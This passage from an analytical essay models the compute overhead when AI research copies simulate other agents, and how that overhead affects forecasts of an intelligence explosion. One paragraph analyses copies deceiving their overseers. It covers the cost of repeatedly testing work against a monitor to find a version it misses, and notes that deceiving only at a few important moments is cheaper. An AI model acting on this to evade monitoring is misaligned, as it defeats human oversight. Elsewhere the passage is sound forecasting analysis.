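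In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI to examine the length of tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time in the company's real work. He found that this length grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* had projected. He argues that forecasts based on tidy tests overstate what AI can do in real work.

### A million copies with modelling overhead

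Neither Dean nor Tadepalli calculated how modelling other agents would affect these figures. The calculations below combine their figures with assumed amounts of modelling, and are not a forecast of how much modelling an AI would do.

Suppose a copy runs 1,000 rollouts for each decision that depends on another agent. Suppose also that the other agent is an equal mind, so each rollout takes as much compute as the copy's own thinking about the decision. If a share f of its decisions need this, the overhead formula becomes m = 1 + 1,000f. The company can absorb the overhead by running fewer copies or by running them more slowly:

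| Decisions modelled | m | Copies at 50 times human speed | Speed of a million copies, compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000,000 | 50 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 500,000 | 25 times |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 91,000 | 4.5 times |
| 1 in 10 | 101 | 9,900 | half |
| All | 1,001 | 1,000 | a twentieth |

The speeds in the last column are somewhat low, because slower copies can share chips more efficiently.

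The company could also keep all million copies at full speed by giving them more of its compute. If m were 2, their share would rise from 6 to 12 percent. If m were about 17, they would need all of the company's compute, leaving none for experiments, training or customers.

These results depend heavily on how the copies model other agents. If they use a small imitation model that takes 1/150 as much compute as a copy, m is only 7.7, even with 1,000 rollouts for every decision. If a quick filter reduced the rollouts from 1,000 to ten, m would be 11 even with full simulation, not counting the filter's own compute.

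Brain emulation would take far more computing. A two-trillion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP to do what Dean counts as one second of human thought. Emulating a brain for that second, at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, takes roughly 190,000 times as much. If each modelled decision took 1,000 emulated rollouts, modelling one decision in 190 million would double the copies' computing.

### Which work needs predictions of other agents

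Dean's million copies are AI researchers, and most of their work requires little modelling of other agents. They can check a program by running tests, and no opponent adapts to their plans. They do have to find out how a newly trained model behaves, but they usually do that by running it, which the forecast already counts under experiments. The copies also have to coordinate, but they can exchange messages instead of simulating each other.

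Negotiating for chips, persuading officials and competing with a rival company depend much more on how others will respond. Even then, the copies may not need many rollouts, as Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with AI persuaders showed. A contract for a billion dollars' worth of chips is important enough to justify thousands of rollouts, but a company may face few such decisions.

How modelling is divided among the copies doesn't affect the company's total compute if the average is the same. For example, m is 11 if every copy models one decision in 100, and also if one copy in 100 negotiates and models every decision while the rest do research without any modelling. In the second case, the company could pause the negotiating copies with almost no effect on its research.

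Coding would need more modelling if the copies were trying to deceive their overseers. Dean assumed that a monitoring model, using about a tenth of the compute, would check roughly half of what the AI systems read and write. If a copy had access to that monitor and tested every piece of work on it once, m would be 1.1. If it tested 1,000 versions of each piece to find one the monitor would miss, m would be 101, and the research would nearly stop. Such a copy would do better to deceive only at a few important moments.

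### How long the overhead delays progress

Suppose software efficiency grows g-fold a year, and a constant overhead divides the useful work the company's chips can do by m. To get back to the same amount of work, efficiency has to grow m-fold. If this takes t years, then:

g^t = m, so t = ln m / ln g

The table gives the delay for two growth rates. The 13-fold rate is the yearly fall in the price of a fixed level of AI performance, and the threefold rate is closer to the gain from better algorithms alone.

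| m | Delay at 13-fold growth | Delay at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |

More chips would shorten these delays. Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year. With efficiency also growing threefold a year, useful work would grow about tenfold a year, so an m of 10 would cause a delay of about a year.

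The delay also depends on which work has the overhead. If only the negotiators have it, research can keep accelerating. In the third quarter of 2027, the scenario has AI progress running at 50 times its normal pace, so 2.1 years of normal progress would take about 15 days. If the researchers have the overhead too, it slows them before the acceleration begins, and the company must make up most of the difference at roughly today's pace.

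### Can overhead prevent an explosion?

A constant overhead doesn't change whether an explosion is possible in Tadepalli's model, which requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI researchers to improve fast enough. His formula for efficiency is:

efficiency = c × A^η

Here A is the level of AI technology, c is a constant, and η, the efficiency elasticity, is the percentage by which efficiency rises when A rises by 1 percent. A constant overhead divides c by m. The condition for an explosion depends on η, on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and on how much researchers duplicate one another's work, but not on c. With an m of 10, an explosion would start later and run more slowly at first, but it would still accelerate.

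An overhead that grows with capability could prevent the explosion. If m grows in proportion to A^θ, useful efficiency grows only as A^(η − θ). The efficiency return, which has to stay above 1, falls in the same proportion:

1.07 × (1 − θ/η)

This drops below 1 once θ exceeds about 6.5 percent of η, which means the overhead grows by at least 16 percent for every tenfold gain in efficiency. Tadepalli similarly notes that governments could rule out an explosion in his model by lowering the efficiency return by about 6 percent.

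The threshold is low only because Tadepalli's central estimate is barely above 1. At 2.52, the top of his 95 percent interval, the growing overhead would have to cancel 60 percent of the efficiency elasticity to prevent an explosion. At 0.45, the bottom, there would be no explosion even without overhead.

It isn't clear that overhead would grow. If the other agents improve as fast as the planner, a rollout still takes about as much compute as the planner's own thinking. If they are people, who stay much the same while AI becomes more efficient, predicting them should take less compute each year. Overhead would grow if planners used their extra ability to consider more options, look further ahead or model rivals in more depth. They would have little reason to do so unless the extra planning was worth more than the research it displaced, although a competitor that planned further ahead could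 make it necessary.

Suppose planners choose among ten options per turn and look one turn further ahead every time efficiency improves 1,000-fold. The overhead then grows about tenfold each time, so θ is a third of η. If all of the AI's work had this overhead, the efficiency return would fall to 0.71, and progress would slow down.

### When only some tasks have the overhead

Tadepalli treats research tasks as complements, with a σ of 0.61, so a company has to spend more compute on the tasks with the overhead. If AI does all the work, a share p of tasks has overhead m, and the company divides its compute as well as possible, the overhead on the whole is:

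M = [(1 − p) + p × m^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks with overhead | M when those tasks have an m of 10 | M when those tasks have an m of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 9 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 200 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

An overhead of 1,000 on one task in 100 reduces total output by less than a third, because the company can do somewhat less of that task. If the company had to do all its tasks in fixed proportions, M would be about 11, as it was when the copies modelled one decision in 100.

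The company could also leave the affected tasks to its human staff, but those tasks would then eventually limit progress.

If the overhead keeps growing, the affected tasks take up a growing share of the compute. In the example of planners who look ever further ahead, the efficiency return falls below 1 when those tasks use about 20 percent of the compute. If the tasks start with no overhead and make up 10 percent of all tasks, they reach that share after software has become about 430 times as efficient. If they make up 1 percent, they reach it after software has become about 44 billion times as efficient. Forethought put the total room for software improvement at about a trillionfold, so in the 1 percent case most of the explosion would already have happened.
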